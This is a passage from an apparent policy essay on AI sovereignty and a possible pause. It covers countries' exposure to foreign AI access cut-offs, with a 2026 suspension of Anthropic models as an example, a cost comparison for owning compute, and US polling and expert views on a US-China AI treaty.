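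Access to models can change even faster than access to chips. In June 2026, foreign nationals lost access to two of Anthropic's advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Access was later restored, which limited the harm. But the suspension was based on nationality, so customers could not have avoided it by keeping their promises. A ministry or hospital abroad that had built its work around one of these models would have needed a substitute immediately.

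How exposed a country is depends on what it holds on its own soil.

| What the country relies on | What the supplier's government can do | How long the country can carry on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An account with a foreign AI company | Order the company to close it | Hours or days |
| Rented chips in another country | Ban remote access | Hours or days, and it may lose files it hasn't copied |
| Its own chips, running a foreign company's model | Stop new chips and withdraw the model | Until it finds another model |
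| Its own chips and a copy of the weights | Stop new chips and updates | Years, while the system gradually falls behind |

If the chips needed regular permission from abroad, as some schemes for mutual shutdown power propose, even the last arrangement could end overnight.

Owning computing power may be worth the extra cost even if a cut-off from foreign suppliers is unlikely. Suppose a country saves 30 points a year by renting computing power from abroad but would lose 500 if it were suddenly cut off. It does better with its own machines if the chance of a cut-off is above 6% a year. A small country that uses AI mainly to answer letters might lose only 50 points, so with the same savings, renting would be cheaper unless the chance of a cut-off was above 60% a year.

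These episodes support Abecassis and colleagues' distrust of access that depends on a foreign provider's goodwill, but they don't show that every country needs its own frontier model. A government could keep an older, openly available model on its own chips for essential services and rent better ones for other uses. It could also ask a supplier for several months' notice and compensation if access ends early. Compensation wouldn't replace the service, though, as Iran learned from its stake in Eurodif.

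Countries that depend on American AI matter to a pause because they may promise not to build frontier models in return for access to American ones. Each suspension of that access would give them a reason to reconsider.

### Public support and expert doubts

Polls in the United States show more support for slowing AI than for racing ahead, but few of the questions describe an actual agreement. In spring 2023, after the open letter calling for a six-month pause, the research group Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 American adults. It estimated that 51% of the public would support a pause on AI research and 25% would oppose one. YouGov polls at about the same time, using several wordings, found 58% to 61% in favour.

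The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, published a later survey of 2,000 American adults in October 2025. It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Respondents who hold either view might still reject a treaty that let China catch up.

Two specialists on the two countries' relations expect much less than a treaty. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to allow talks, but calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, expects cooperation on a few shared interests and thinks the two sides could take up harder subjects once they trust each other more. These are individual judgements, and neither man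 was asked how the odds would change after a serious accident.

A more useful poll would mention the concessions an agreement would require. Pollsters could ask Americans whether they would accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres if American inspectors could visit Chinese ones, and ask people in China the equivalent question.
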